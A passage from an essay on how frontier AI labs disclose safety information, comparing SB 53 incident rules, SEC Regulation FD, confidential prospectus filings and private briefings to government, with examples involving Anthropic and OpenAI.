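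The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law that would count any unauthorised removal, even if no one is hurt. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI wouldn't have qualified under either definition, because the hacker took conversations about the technology, not a model.

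A legal duty can also make a company promise less. To satisfy SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objected that the compliance document contains nothing binding about internal models. Thezvi sees this as proof that a lab will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a lab that could be penalized for breaking a published promise will want to promise only what it is sure it can do. But the document officials can enforce is then the weaker of the two.

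For investors, the main American rule is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000. If a listed company gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and within about a day if it was accidental. Information is important, or "material", if a reasonable investor would want it when deciding whether to buy or sell.

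Anthropic has been subject to this rule since its shares began trading on 19 November. The rule also applies to Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose obligations cover xAI. It doesn't apply to OpenAI, so Altman could still privately show a venture fund the company's internal test scores. If Amodei did the same with a fund that hadn't agreed to keep the scores secret, Anthropic would probably have to publish them.

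Regulation FD therefore turns some private disclosures into public ones, which both citizens and rivals can read. It may also lead executives to tell investors less, since telling no one is legal unless another rule requires disclosure. For safety purposes, it has large gaps. It doesn't cover ordinary conversations with governments, customers or the press, or with anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement, such as an embedded evaluator. It also doesn't cover frightening test results that wouldn't affect the share price.

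Companies preparing to list may first submit drafts of their prospectus in confidence, as Anthropic did on 1 June. That day, Anthropic announced only that it had submitted a draft and hadn't yet set the price or the number of shares. But a company must publish the prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts its road show for investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Anthropic filed publicly almost five months after submitting the first draft. The public filing contained more about risks than the confidential version Reuters had seen, so comparing the drafts could show what the company had at first left out, though some of the additions may describe events that happened after the earlier version was written.

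### Telling only the government

Private disclosure to officials looks like an attractive compromise because officials have the authority to act and rivals learn nothing. Dawn reported that Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked labs to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity testing before release. Amodei has proposed that labs describe their defences against theft to the public in general terms and give the details to a government agency that asks for them, which seems sensible. The announcement about weak cryptography followed a similar pattern.

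Leaks are the obvious danger of briefing officials in confidence. In 2026 journalists obtained both Anthropic's draft bill and its draft prospectus, and unauthorized users got into Mythos on its first day. The harm depends on what leaks. A rival that learns a training method may catch up by months, but one that learns a test score or a forecast gets roughly what a press release would have given it. So the information safest to give officials in confidence is often information the lab could just as well have published. The main exceptions are details that would help an attacker exploit a problem before anyone can fix it.

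Governments also have their own interests. A government that privately learns how far ahead a lab is may regulate it, or take over the work and race another country. Its relations with the lab may already be bad. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

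A lab in that position might hesitate to report its worst test results frankly to the same government. If officials then banned one of its models, the public could not tell whether they had acted on evidence or on a grudge. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam made the related complaint that Amodei's November essay has pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

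The biggest drawback of confidential disclosure may be the loss of outside criticism. People in Congress had Anthropic's draft bill before Politico did, but the company promised to change it only after Politico reported on it. METR compared the August risk report with internal data and found that the report understated how fast research was speeding up. Few government offices have staff who could do the same, and an official who receives a misleading summary in confidence can't easily ask an independent expert what is wrong with it.

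The rule on draft prospectuses suggests a way to keep some of the benefits of both confidential and public disclosure. Officials see the document first, and the company must publish it, with every earlier version, before it can sell shares. A law could treat confidential safety reports the same way, with publication due before a model's release or after a fixed number of months. This would work well for a software flaw that somebody can repair before publication, but less well for an explanation of why a lab's research has sped up, because a rival could still use it once it was published.
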